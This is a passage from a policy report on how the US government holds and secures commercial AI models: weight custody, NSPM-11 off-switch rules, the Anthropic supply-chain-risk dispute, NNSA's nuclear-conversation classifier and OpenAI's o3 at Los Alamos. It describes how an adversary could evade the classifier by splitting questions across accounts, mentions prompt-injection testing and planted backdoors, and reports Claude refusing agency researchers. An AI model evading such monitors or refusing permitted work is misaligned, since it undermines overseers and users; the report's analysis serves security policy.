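| Open-weight model | Anyone, except for versions that the department has fine-tuned | Whoever runs the machine | Whoever runs the machine | No limit | Probably NVIDIA's and Reflection's models under the May 2026 agreements |

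The weights are safest in the developer's own cloud because this requires no extra copies, while government hardware is best for protecting the prompts and keeping the model running. In a classified cloud, the developer and the government both have to trust the cloud company.

The July 2025 contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI paid for two years of work on prototypes, according to Bowden's *Pentagon Awards Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI Contracts* (2025). The companies could host these prototypes in different ways, so the contracts don't all belong in the same category.

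GenAI.mil opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini. Google runs its own cloud, so the weights probably never left its control. OpenAI's earlier ChatGPT Gov can run in Microsoft's cloud (SiliconANGLE, 2026), so ChatGPT Mil may too. Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* reports that officials also want to extend GenAI.mil to Impact Levels 6 and 7. That would require copies of the models on classified networks.

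One official told Vincent that GenAI.mil has no API access, which makes it harder to collect answers in bulk for distillation but also makes the site less useful. The same official pays for Claude at home and can do in 20 minutes with it what takes four hours on government systems. If officials take sensitive work home to save time, the department loses custody of the data completely.

The eight companies in the May 2026 agreements have different roles. Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and Oracle rent out cloud computing, OpenAI and Google supply closed models, and SpaceX, now the parent of xAI, supplies Grok. NVIDIA and Reflection develop open-weight models. The Department of War announced that all eight would "provide resources to deploy their capabilities" at both levels, but did not say who holds the weights.

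### What the contracts reveal

The news site The Intercept sued for the 2025 contracts under the Freedom of Information Act and obtained more than 400 pages, many heavily redacted, about the contracts and later changes to them. Its article *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) reports that all four contracts have an "information sharing" provision, under which data passes in both directions.

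OpenAI's contract of 27 February 2026 is the only released contract that covers classified networks. It lets OpenAI place engineers with military units, including the combatant commands that direct operations. The government blacked out the contract's entire "System Oversight" section. The released Google and xAI documents have no such section, but those companies' classified agreements, which the government hasn't yet released, might have one.

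OpenAI published its own account, *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), the day after signing. Together, the two sources answer only some of the questions about custody:

| Subject | What is public | What isn't |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | OpenAI supplies its models only through a cloud and puts none on "edge devices", meaning computers outside a data centre, such as those in drones | Who runs the cloud, how many copies exist, who holds the encryption keys and who deletes the copies when the contract ends |
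| Prompts | The 2025 contracts provide for sharing data in both directions | How long anyone may keep prompts, and whether OpenAI may train on them |
| Staff | OpenAI engineers with clearances help users, and its cleared safety researchers are "in the loop" | How many there are, and whether they can read prompts or weights |
| Changes | OpenAI runs and updates its own safety filters | Whether the department must approve an update |
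| Incidents | Nothing | How soon each side must tell the other about a theft or leak |

Prototype agreements often fall outside the usual procurement rules, so the 72-hour reporting duty for defence contractors may not apply to the AI developers. A developer whose weights are stored in someone else's classified cloud needs a reporting duty more than most suppliers do, because it can't monitor that network.

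OpenAI said in March that its agreement with the Defence Department didn't cover the department's intelligence agencies, and that the NSA would need a new agreement to use OpenAI's services. The NSA could therefore be helping to protect a model it had no contract to use.

One disputed document concerns who decides how the model behaves. It describes "OpenAI Mission Models" for national security work that would have "minimal refusal rates". According to The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026), a government lawyer confirmed that the document was the signed contract but withdrew the confirmation within hours. OpenAI says it rejected the phrase about refusal rates and that the department agreed to remove it. The department says the phrase appears in no active contract with OpenAI.

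The February contract has a section with the same heading, on testing and refining Mission Models, but its text is blacked out. Refining a model would produce a new set of weights. If the department paid for that work and supplied the data, the contract would need to settle whether OpenAI could keep a copy of the weights and whether the department could move its own copy to another cloud.

Other parts of the government may not be learning from these deals either. GAO, the audit office of Congress, found that the Defence Department and three other agencies weren't prepared to share lessons about buying AI because their policies didn't require them to collect any. Such lessons would include which contract terms on data rights work well. An official negotiating the next agreement may therefore have to solve problems that a colleague has already solved.

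### The rule against off switches

Section 2(c) of NSPM-11 requires agencies to ensure that no company or adversary can "prevent use of, disable or degrade, or materially modify" an AI system that the military depends on, unless the government knows and approves. Agencies may do this "through contractual clauses or other means".

A contractual clause is inexpensive and leaves the weights where they are. But it only forbids a company to switch off the model, while the memorandum refers to having the capability to do so. A developer that runs the model in its own cloud has that capability, and so does a cloud company that runs a classified cloud. Read literally, the rule therefore favours government hardware and open-weight models. It also covers adversaries, who could take over a developer's update system and use it to sabotage the model.

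The department could reduce that risk by requiring two digital signatures on every update. The developer would sign to confirm that the update was genuine, and the department would sign after testing it. Neither could change the model alone. Requiring both signatures would delay updates, which matters when an update fixes a security flaw that attackers are already using.

OpenAI's published terms are hard to reconcile with section 2(c). In February the company said it kept "full discretion" over its safety filters and could update them to check that nobody crossed its limits on use. It also said it could end the contract if the department broke the terms. A filter can block particular uses of the model, and ending the contract could prevent all use. OpenAI wrote this more than three months before NSPM-11. Its May agreement may have changed the terms, but neither side has published that agreement's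 terms.

Confidential computing keeps weights encrypted even from a machine's administrators, but it can also let the developer disable the model by withholding a key that the server needs each time it restarts. To prevent this, the department would need a spare key or its own key service, and the developer would then have to trust the department with the key to its weights.

None of this removes refusals that training has built into the weights. The same problem arises under the *Proposed Government AI System Terms and Conditions*, civilian terms drafted by the General Services Administration, which buys for many agencies. A developer would keep ownership of its base model and give agencies a licence that it couldn't revoke during the contract. The system would not be allowed to refuse a request because of the developer's own policies, but the developer wouldn't have to retrain the model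 or alter its weights. It could therefore comply by switching off the filters around the model, even if the model itself still refused some requests.

### How many copies

Section 4(f) of NSPM-11 gave officials until 3 October 2026 to start the joint exchanges of data and models across separate secure networks. The memorandum doesn't specify whether users of an exchange would receive copies of a model or only be able to query a shared one.

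Giving each site its own copy of the weights is simpler than running a shared server, which isolated networks can't reach. But each extra copy is another that could be stolen. Suppose eight sites hold the same weights, and each has a 1 per cent chance of losing them in a given year. If the risks are independent, the chance that at least one site loses the weights is 7.7 per cent in a year (1 − 0.99^8) and 33 per cent over five years.

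The sites' risks probably wouldn't be independent, because the sites would run much of the same software and might receive updates from the same source. If half of each site's risk came from a shared cause, such as a corrupted update that exposed all eight at once, the chance of at least one theft would fall to about 4.4 per cent a year. If all the risk were shared, it would be 1 per cent, the same as for a single site. A thief needs only one copy, so an attack that exposes all eight sites does the developer little more harm than an attack that exposes one.

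However, this calculation holds each site's risk at 1 per cent, and connections between sites may raise it. An attacker who compromises the account of an administrator with access to three sites can get into all three, and one who breaks into a single site can learn how to attack the others. A capable attacker will also look for the weakest site. If one of the eight has a 10 per cent chance of losing the weights and the others stay at 1 per cent, the chance that at least one site loses them is 16 per cent. Closing the weakest site would cut that to 6.8 per cent. The department should therefore inspect the worst site before debating whether eight is too many.

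The military does need more than one copy in case a site fails during a war. Suppose each site has a 5 per cent chance of being out of action at a critical moment, again independently:

| Sites | Chance of at least one theft in a year | Chance that every site is out of action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 5% |
| 2 | 2.0% | 0.25% |
| 3 | 3.0% | 0.01% |
| 8 | 7.7% | Almost zero |

A second copy of a model is well worth its risk, but an eighth adds almost nothing to reliability if the same users can reach all of them. A copy on a Secret network doesn't help an analyst whose documents are all on a Top Secret one. The department might therefore have good reasons to keep eight copies, such as needing two on each of four isolated networks.

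If networks shared a model's answers, fewer of them would need their own copy of its weights. Cross-domain guards can inspect data passing between networks of different classification, and a text prompt is small enough to check. Fewer copies would reduce the risk to the developer's model, but the guard would increase the risk to the government's data by creating a new route through which secrets could leave the more sensitive network.

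These risks add to the risk to the developer's own copies. If the developer has a 5 per cent yearly chance of losing its weights, eight classified government sites at 1 per cent each raise the combined chance to 12.3 per cent. At 0.1 per cent each, they raise it to only 5.8 per cent. Nobody has published real probabilities for the developer or the sites, so a developer can't tell which case is more realistic without seeing how well the sites protect its weights.

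NSPM-11 also directs agencies to use models from several companies. The same administrators would then have more models to guard, though no single developer's weights would be in more places. Deleting old versions promptly would help, because forgotten copies are still valuable to adversaries.

### The dispute with Anthropic

The department began using Anthropic's Claude in military operations in 2024, according to the court order in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). Anthropic was the first AI company to put its models on the department's classified systems. In January 2026 the department asked to use the models for "all lawful purposes", but Anthropic refused to allow their use for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons.

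The department's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans or in weapons that operate without human involvement, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. The two sides therefore disagreed mainly about whether a supplier could write limits into the contract, and less about what the military planned to do. Emil Michael, the department's technology chief, later described broader restrictions, telling CNBC that Anthropic's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

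On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, with six months to phase them out. On 3 March Hegseth formally designated the company a supply chain risk under two laws. The department had usually kept that label for foreign companies. Anthropic challenged the two designations in separate courts.

In August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled for Anthropic on the first law. She found that the designation was invalid and that the government had unconstitutionally punished the company for speaking publicly. Her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) calls the government's record of its reasons "slim".

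On 25 September the D.C. Circuit appeals court ruled two to one for the department on the second law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act. The majority didn't dispute Lin's finding that Anthropic had no bad motive, but held that the law doesn't require one, as Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains. The department had given evidence that Claude refused to answer researchers at one agency, and that Anthropic had objected to a possible operation. The majority thought it reasonable to fear that a refusal during fighting could cost lives. Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she read the second law as requiring malice too.

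By the majority's reasoning, taking physical control of a model doesn't remove its developer's influence. The government dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate Claude Gov, the government version of Claude, after installation. The court still found the risk sufficient because Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send updates, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The same reasoning could apply to any closed model on the department's networks, since its developer trained it and would normally supply the next version.

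The America First Policy Institute, a conservative research group that supported the government in court, argues that officials answerable to the president should control the conduct of war. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, it says a supplier's power to withhold or alter vital technology is an operational risk even if the supplier doesn't intend sabotage. This is the department's best argument, because a commander can't safely plan around a tool that may refuse. But it is a stronger reason to buy another model than to bar contractors from using Claude in their work for the department.

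On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear its case, arguing that the ruling gives Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth "virtually unchecked power" over contractors and that he skipped the notice the law requires, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). A week later, 17 former national security officials supported the request. According to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*, they object that Hegseth announced the designation four days before he formally made it, so the reasons came after the decision. They also warn that developers may stop building in safeguards if the department can punish them for any it dislikes.

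The government opposed a rehearing on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The full court doesn't appear to have decided whether to grant one by early December 2026, so the second designation remains in force. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to grant the rehearing because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

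### Security cooperation after the break

The dispute tests whether a developer and the department can disagree about how to use a model and still work together to protect it. Some cooperation clearly continued. In May Michael called Mythos, an Anthropic model that is good at finding software flaws, "a separate national security moment" and said the whole government was handling it. In September the NSA, which is part of the department, joined a public warning about Chinese distillation that supported several of Anthropic's accusations. In December Anthropic backed the government's encryption effort.

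Claude also stayed in military use for months. CNBC reported that the department used it in the Iran war after the talks had failed. This is some evidence against the fear that a supplier will cut off the military during a dispute, though it doesn't show whether Anthropic could have cut off access.

Most of the known cooperation concerned dangers to the government or to American industry as a whole. No public information shows whether the NSA still warns Anthropic about attacks on the company's network or tests its defences, though the law allows the department to do both.

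The lawsuit may have made other developers more cautious. Anthropic later resolved the refusals that the court cited, but they still counted against the company. A developer that finds a flaw in its classified model could worry that reporting it will help the department blacklist the company as a supply chain risk. The department could ease that worry by promising in its contracts not to base such a designation on security flaws that developers report promptly. OpenAI, which gained classified work after the break, told the government that it shouldn't designate Anthropic a supply chain risk and asked it to offer all developers the same terms.

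Ending a contract also leaves copies behind. Michael told Vincent that about 90 per cent of the department's classified AI work had moved to other models by 10 September, and that he expected the rest to follow by the end of the month. In November he said the department no longer used Claude for war or supply chain activities. Neither statement covers what happened to the weights on the classified networks. The department would have to keep or destroy any copy that contained secrets, and Anthropic probably couldn't inspect the machines to confirm that its model was gone. A contract could require the cloud company to destroy the encryption keys in front of a cleared witness from each side, which would make every copy encrypted with those keys unreadable at once.

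## Nuclear secrets and shared computing at the Energy Department's laboratories

The Energy Department's weapons laboratories also run a commercial model on a classified network. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954, rather than the ordinary classification rules, governs much of the information there. The Act can also apply to information that a private company produces on its own.

### Restricted Data

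Restricted Data is the Act's main category of nuclear secrets. The Code of Federal Regulations, which collects federal agencies' rules, defines it as all data about the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material (mainly plutonium and enriched uranium), and the use of that material to produce energy. It excludes data that officials have declassified or moved to another category.

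Ordinary military information becomes secret when an official decides to classify it. The Energy Department instead presumes that any new information fitting the definition of Restricted Data is classified until the head of its Office of Classification decides. A Los Alamos physicist who works out a new weapon design on a whiteboard has created a secret before anyone else reads it. Lawyers call such information "born secret". The rules define information as facts or knowledge, "as opposed to the medium in which it is contained", so a chatbot's answer can count just as a blueprint can. Unlike many ordinary secrets, Restricted Data is never declassified automatically after a set number of years.

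The rules apply to any person or company that generates information that might be Restricted Data. But under *§ 1045.90* of the Code of Federal Regulations, only the Energy Secretary or Deputy Secretary can classify private information that the government doesn't own or control, and they must do so in writing. The department then has to publish a notice, which can leave out the details. "Born secret" is therefore too simple a description of a private discovery, because the government has to take a formal step to classify it, even though the definition of Restricted Data covers it from the start.

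### A secret assembled from public parts

Suppose a student asks a commercial chatbot a series of questions about nuclear physics. The model combines public sources (a declassified history, a textbook and two papers on metals) and works out, without any theft or leak, a dimension that weapon designers still keep secret.

In 1979, the journalist Howard Morland did something similar, using public sources and interviews to write an article for *The Progressive*, an American magazine, about how a hydrogen bomb works. The government got a court order blocking the article, but dropped the case after a newspaper printed similar information. No appeals court ever ruled on whether the government can keep someone's own deductions secret.

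The chatbot's answer would be even harder to classify. The Secretary would have to publish a notice, and even a notice without details would reveal that someone had recently found a correct answer. The model might also give thousands of wrong answers to similar questions, so classifying only the correct one would help an adversary pick it out.

The developer can't solve the problem alone, because its engineers don't know the true dimension and can't tell a dangerously accurate answer from a wrong one. If they ask the Energy Department, a direct answer would disclose the secret. For this reason, the department has a "no comment" policy under which people with access to Restricted Data don't confirm or deny the accuracy of nuclear information that appears in public.

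If a government scientist at Los Alamos asked the same model the same question, the department would presume the answer was classified as soon as it appeared, because her work belongs to the government. The same model can therefore give a student an unclassified answer and a weapons scientist Restricted Data.

### Telling a company what to look for

NNSA, the agency responsible for the country's warheads, began testing Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet in April 2024, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info*. Its staff tried to get the model to reveal information that could help someone make a weapon. They worked in a top-secret environment, where Anthropic believed no frontier model had been tested before. There, testers can ask questions that contain real secrets and compare the answers with the real figures, while keeping both the secrets and the figures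 out of the company's ordinary logs.

The pilot was due to run until February 2025 and also covered the newer Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic didn't disclose the findings, so outsiders can't tell whether either model came close to producing a secret.

Anthropic says NNSA gave it a set of risk indicators for telling worrying conversations about weapons from harmless ones about energy, medicine or policy. NNSA couldn't give the company a list of the model's correct answers, since that would reveal secrets, so it wrote the indicators at a classification level that it could share with the company's staff. Anthropic then used them to build a classifier that separates the two kinds of conversation.

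An indicator can describe a question without containing its answer. For example, a hypothetical rule could flag anyone who asks for the exact measurements of a component but not someone who asks what the component does. Anthropic could enforce that rule without knowing the measurements.

The list still reveals something, because a very specific indicator would show an adversary which question matters. NNSA can make the indicators broader or add decoys, but either would cause more false alarms. An adversary could also learn about the list by sending many slightly different questions and noting which ones the classifier blocks. If the classifier only alerts Anthropic's staff, the user learns nothing from it, but the model may have answered before anyone can act. Anthropic says its system monitors a percentage of Claude's traffic, but doesn't say whether a flag stops the answer.

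### How well the classifier works

Anthropic announced the classifier on 21 August 2025, according to Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025). NNSA had to protect classified information and Anthropic had to protect its users' conversations, so they needed test examples that both could see. Anthropic used sample prompts from NNSA to generate artificial ones, some worrying and some harmless. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* puts the number at more than 300. Anthropic ran the prompts through the classifier and sent the results to NNSA, which checked the labels. Anthropic then made changes and repeated the process.

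The classifier detected 94.8 per cent of the prompts about nuclear weapons and wrongly flagged none of the harmless ones. Overall, 96.2 per cent of its labels were correct.

The classifier's only errors were the 5.2 per cent of harmful prompts that it missed, which made up 3.8 per cent of all the prompts. Harmful prompts must therefore have been about 73 per cent of the total (3.8 ÷ 5.2). In a test of 300 prompts, that means about 219 were harmful, of which the classifier missed 11, and only about 81 were harmless. A classifier that wrongly flagged 3.6 per cent of harmless prompts would still have a one-in-20 chance of flagging none of the 81. The test therefore included too few harmless prompts to support Anthropic's suggestion that the system "would not flag" legitimate discussions.

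Almost everyone who asks about nuclear subjects has an innocent reason, so most flags could still be false alarms, as with the classifiers that look for distillation. When events in the Middle East drew attention to nuclear weapons, for example, the classifier flagged people who were only discussing the news. Anthropic corrected these errors with a second tool that summarises several flagged conversations together for context. The classifier did catch members of Anthropic's red team, who didn't know it was running, but their prompts were deliberately alarming and so easier to spot than a careful adversary's questions. Anthropic hasn't published error rates for live traffic, and it would struggle to count the worrying conversations that the classifier missed.

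A careful adversary could split a project into dozens of innocent questions, send them from different accounts and combine the answers offline. The model would supply only the public parts of the project, and no single conversation would need to look alarming. The classifier is better suited to catching someone who asks directly or keeps returning to the subject.

Anthropic planned to share its approach with other developers through the Frontier Model Forum, and a spokesperson told FedScoop that those developers could easily adopt it. But someone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer can leave the classifier out.

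It's unclear whether NNSA still tests Claude. In February 2026, President Trump ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and neither side appears to have said what happened to the testing. The White House later told agencies to end contracts with companies that act against its AI policies, but allowed exceptions for "test and evaluation arrangements". NNSA would have good reason to seek an exception, because tests of a 2024 model reveal little about what later models can work out.

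### OpenAI's weights at Los Alamos

NNSA's laboratories tested what information the public might get from Claude, but they use OpenAI's models in their own research. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced in January 2025 that it would install one of OpenAI's reasoning models on Venado, its newest supercomputer. OpenAI's *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* named Microsoft as a partner in the work.

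In May 2025, an OpenAI representative accompanied by armed security brought the weights to the laboratory in locked metal briefcases, according to Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*. Carrying the weights by hand avoided sending them over a network, where someone might intercept them.

OpenAI's o3 model runs on Venado, a computer with 2,560 of NVIDIA's Grace Hopper chips that is now on a classified network with no connection to the internet. Researchers at Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia share it and type questions from their desktop computers much as they would with an ordinary chatbot. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) lists the ageing of plutonium and safeguards against biological threats among the subjects they study. Gary Grider, the laboratory's head of high-performance computing, told Vox that demand was overwhelming and that he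 was surprised "how fast people became dependent on it".

Here the government has the weights on its own hardware. The Defence Department hasn't publicly confirmed using this arrangement. If nothing connects OpenAI to the machine, it can't change or switch off the model remotely, which fits the White House's rule that no company should be able to disable a system the government depends on. OpenAI also has to trust the laboratory, which the private contractor Triad National Security runs for NNSA. The public accounts don't cover who holds any encryption keys, whether OpenAI can inspect the machine, or who will destroy the weights when the work ends.

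Isolation also makes the model harder to update, because someone has to bring in each new version by hand. OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, so if nobody has replaced it, weapons scientists are using a much weaker model than the public can buy.

The laboratory keeps some nuclear data off its networks. Grider showed Vox's reporter a library of magnetic tapes that a robot fetches and reads, and said it held "the world's nuclear information". Someone who gained access to o3 couldn't simply ask it to search those tapes. Vox also reports that results from the more than 1,000 US nuclear tests are now training data for AI, but doesn't specify which models the laboratory trains on them. If o3 were one of them, the weights of the laboratory's copy would probably hold Restricted Data, and OpenAI could never take them back to an ordinary office.

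Moving Venado to the classified network interrupted several unclassified research projects. Los Alamos therefore planned two more supercomputers for the summer of 2026, Mission for weapons research and Vision for less sensitive science. Buying two machines is expensive, but it avoids switching one machine back and forth between weapons data and visiting scientists' work.

### The Genesis Mission

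The department also wants to connect its laboratories more closely to companies and universities. Trump launched the Genesis Mission for this purpose on 24 November 2025 with Executive Order 14363 (Federal Register, *Launching the Genesis Mission*, 2025). The order creates a shared platform of supercomputers, cloud services, scientific models and data, and describes the government's scientific datasets as the world's largest collection.

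Darío Gil, the director of the Genesis Mission, called it a "closed-loop system", according to the American Nuclear Society's *White House to consolidate data and research under AI-driven Genesis Mission* (2025). In this loop, an AI model proposes an experiment, a laboratory or supercomputer carries it out, and the results help train the next model. A partner that supplies the model may therefore also gain from data that nobody else has.

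The order sets security terms for these outside partners, but gives deadlines only for other parts of the work:

| Subject | What the Energy Secretary must do | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Computing | Identify suitable machines in government and industry | 22 February 2026 |
| Data | Choose the first datasets and models, and plan how to add data from universities, companies and other agencies securely | 24 March 2026 |
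| A working platform | Try to demonstrate it on at least one scientific problem | 21 August 2026 |
| Partners' access | Apply "uniform and stringent" rules on data access and cybersecurity, including classification, privacy and export controls | None |
| Vetting | Ensure "the highest standards" of vetting for outside users | None |
| Ownership | Set clear policies on inventions, licences and trade secrets | None |

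This creates an incentive to connect partners first and finish the rules later. The department may have resisted it, since the order also requires the platform to follow existing rules on classification, supply chains and cybersecurity from the start. But the Institute for Law & AI points out that the order doesn't refer to any particular regulation, so much depends on how officials interpret "stringent". The Secretary's first annual report to the president, due on 24 November 2026, must describe the mission's partnerships with companies, but the order doesn't require anyone to publish it.

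Contracts can limit who opens a dataset, but they protect it less well once a company has trained a model on it. Harriet Kung, then acting director of the Energy Department's Office of Science, said the department should give companies "well curated data to help them train, develop and validate new models", according to GovCIO Media & Research's *DOE Accelerates AI Research to Defend Critical Infrastructure*. Such data could produce much better scientific models, but careful curation also makes it more useful to an adversary. The department also can't remove a dataset from a partner's model weights if it later finds that someone included the wrong file.

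Like the Navy's fuel orders, unclassified simulations could reveal a secret when combined. Officials would have to review a partner's whole collection to notice this, and repeat the review whenever the partner added data.

### The testing taskforce and Oak Ridge

The laboratories also test AI models for dangers that the models' developers can't judge. In November 2024 the Biden administration set up the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce, according to the Energy Department's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* (2024). The Commerce Department's AI Safety Institute, since renamed CAISI, chaired it. Ten of the Energy Department's laboratories joined, along with the Defence Department, the NSA, the Department of Homeland Security and the National Institutes of Health. The members were to develop shared tests and run joint red-team exercises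 on nuclear, chemical, biological, cyber and other risks.

A group like this could prevent one agency from clearing a model that another knows to be dangerous. But its original purpose was to carry out Biden's memorandum on AI, which NSPM-11 replaced in June 2026, and public records don't make clear whether it still meets. NSPM-11 gave the Director of National Intelligence and the NSA's director, acting for the Defence Secretary, until 3 October to submit standard testing methods for national security AI. It gave the Energy Department no part in that task, even though the department's NNSA staff are the people who can tell whether a model's answer about a warhead is correct.

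The Center for AI Security Research at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee studies how attackers can manipulate AI systems. Its director, Edmon Begoli, told GovCIO that a human assessment takes many months, while an agency may want to deploy a model within a month. The centre has built a tool called Lantern to evaluate attacks faster, and was preparing another, Photon, to assess large numbers of models on powerful computers. Its partners include the Department of Homeland Security, the Air Force Research Laboratory and DARPA.

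This work could help a laboratory discover that a hidden instruction in a document makes its assistant reveal other files. It doesn't stop someone from copying the model's weights. Begoli also acknowledged that researchers still don't fully understand how models make decisions, so a model that passes every automated test may have a flaw that nobody thought to test for.

### Do the partnerships attract spies?

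*A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs' AI Partnerships*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, argues that these partnerships bring new dangers as well as benefits. It notes that the weapons systems themselves are on isolated networks, but much of the supporting research is not. Companies and laboratories often prepare data, train models and collaborate in less restricted environments, where an intruder looking for a company's trade secrets might also find information related to nuclear work.

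How much a partnership widens the attack surface depends on whether the model moves to the data or the data moves to the partners. At Los Alamos, OpenAI's model moved to the government's data, which created another copy of the weights but put no nuclear data on OpenAI's commercial network. A shared scientific platform sends the laboratories' data out, and adversaries could steal it from any partner that keeps a copy. The CSIS argument is therefore much stronger against a shared platform than against the Los Alamos arrangement.

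The first arrangement also has this problem. Vox reports that Venado moved to its secure network in August 2025, about three months after the weights arrived. If so, a leading commercial model was on a machine that summer that scientists were also using for less sensitive research. Los Alamos said only that the move had happened earlier in the year.

CSIS next argues that better security at the laboratories will push attackers towards weaker partners. It is especially concerned about the American Science Cloud, a proposal to share scientific data between government, universities and industry. It cites Silk Typhoon, a hacking group linked to China that has used stolen API keys and compromised cloud accounts to collect sensitive data. The argument is convincing and agrees with what RAND's experts predicted about less secure copies of weights. But the Silk Typhoon example shows only that these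 methods work, since CSIS doesn't describe an attack on a laboratory through an AI partner. A weak partner also matters only if it holds something valuable or connects to someone who does, and a university that can download climate records shouldn't be able to reach a warhead simulation.

The most serious claim is that the United States could mistake commercial spying for reconnaissance of its nuclear forces. CSIS argues that an intrusion near nuclear systems might provoke a much stronger response than the same theft elsewhere. For this to happen, American officials would have to detect the intrusion, identify the country responsible, misjudge its purpose and decide to retaliate before investigators could correct them. Investigators can often see which files an intruder opened, which would help them distinguish someone who copied only model weights from someone searching for missile plans.

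Past restraint is also evidence against the claim. When Russian intelligence spread malicious code through SolarWinds software in 2020, it reached the Energy Department's business networks. The United States responded to that campaign and other Russian actions by imposing sanctions and expelling ten diplomats. A similar intrusion during a war or a nuclear crisis could be much more dangerous, because officials would have less time and more reason to fear an attack. The chance of a disastrous mistake is probably small, but it's a good reason to keep commercial AI work off any network that supports nuclear command.

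CSIS adds that the risk of retaliation could deter some attackers. A criminal gang may well avoid a nuclear laboratory, since it can find victims that won't attract intelligence agencies' attention. The risk is less likely to deter a foreign state. Suppose its spies think the United States has a 10 per cent chance of tracing an intrusion to them and, if it does, a 5 per cent chance of overreacting. They would then put the chance of an overreaction at 0.5 per cent, which they might accept for a valuable model. CSIS itself says that attackers are hard to identify in cyberspace, which weakens any threat to punish them.

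A spy who wants OpenAI's weights also doesn't need to target Los Alamos, because the company keeps copies for its commercial customers. Deterrence at the laboratory would then send the spy to the developer, as CSIS's point about weaker partners would predict. Any deterrence would come from the danger that Washington might misread a theft, so the government can't strengthen it without making that mistake more likely.

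The partnerships may still be worth the risk. CSIS says AI could find faults in the nuclear stockpile before they become serious, and help defenders detect intruders. It recommends strict approval and identity checks for everyone who uses the Science Cloud, and keeping the most sensitive data inside the laboratories. The department should keep sensitive data there under Genesis as well, by having partners send their models to the laboratories for any work that involves it. Companies that refuse to hand over their weights would have to do without the data.

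## Arguments for and against government help with developers' security

The case for helping developers protect their models, as NSPM-11 offers to do, depends on five premises:

1. A stolen or rebuilt model would give an adversary a lasting gain.
2. Developers spend too little on security, because other people would suffer much of the harm and rivals may not spend as much.
3. The government has intelligence, vetting and testing skills that companies can't buy.
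4. Voluntary partnership is enough.
5. The benefits of the help outweigh its costs.

### Whether the gain would last

Situational Awareness' *Lock Down the Labs* argues that America's investment in AI will not matter "if China or others can simply steal the model weights" or the key algorithmic secrets.

But a leading model does not stay ahead for long. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed ones. A spy who stole a closed model on the day of its release would therefore have something better than a free download for only about four months. The most ambitious state operations that RAND describes can take several years and cost up to $1 billion, which is a lot to spend on such a short lead.

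Thieves may steal a model before its release, however. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority* focuses on this period. Open-weight models take four months to match a released model, so if a developer first tests a model privately for three months, a spy who copies it on the first day is seven months ahead of them. The lag limits the value of a single theft, but an intruder who stays in the developer's network can copy every new model and so never falls behind.

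Wiblin writes in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that it is "entirely possible" that the Chinese government already has such access, and that it would then have more extensive access to frontier models than the US government does. Nobody has publicly confirmed that the Chinese government has this access.

The lag may be short partly because of weak protection. If some open-weight developers caught up by distilling American models, as American companies and agencies allege, better defences would lengthen the lag. The lag can also be longer for particular skills than it is overall. A closed model might be four months ahead in general but a year ahead at finding software flaws, the skill a foreign intelligence service would probably want most.

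A thief also needs computing power. Two terabytes of weights would fill the memory of 25 chips with 80 gigabytes each, not counting the memory each conversation needs. With 5,000 such chips, an intelligence service could run up to 200 copies of the model and have them search foreign software for flaws all day. Offering the model to a whole country's businesses would take far more chips. A shortage of chips therefore limits the economic value of a stolen model much more than its value for spying.

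Because open-weight models eventually catch up with released models, stealing a released model once doesn't give a lasting gain. There is still a case for protecting unreleased models and for expelling an intruder who could take each new one. The lag is also irrelevant to the government's own data, such as the Navy's repair reports, which open-weight models won't contain unless somebody leaks them.

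### Whether developers spend too little

Nevo gives two reasons why companies underinvest in security. The first is that they would suffer only a fraction of the harm from an attack. For example, if a foreign state hid a backdoor in a model to use in a war, the developer's profits wouldn't fall in peacetime.

Suppose a security measure costs $50 million a year and lowers the yearly chance of a theft by two percentage points. A theft would cost the developer $1 billion and everyone else $9 billion. The measure saves the developer an average of $20 million a year, so it isn't worth buying for the developer alone. But it saves the country an average of $200 million a year, four times what it costs. If the government did $35 million worth of the work each year, the developer would pay $15 million to save $20 million, and would probably agree.

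Nevo's second reason is competition. Two rivals might each accept a three-month delay for better security if the other did too, but neither wants to go first. A common standard could solve this problem, but free advice from the NSA doesn't, because the company that follows the advice still loses the three months.

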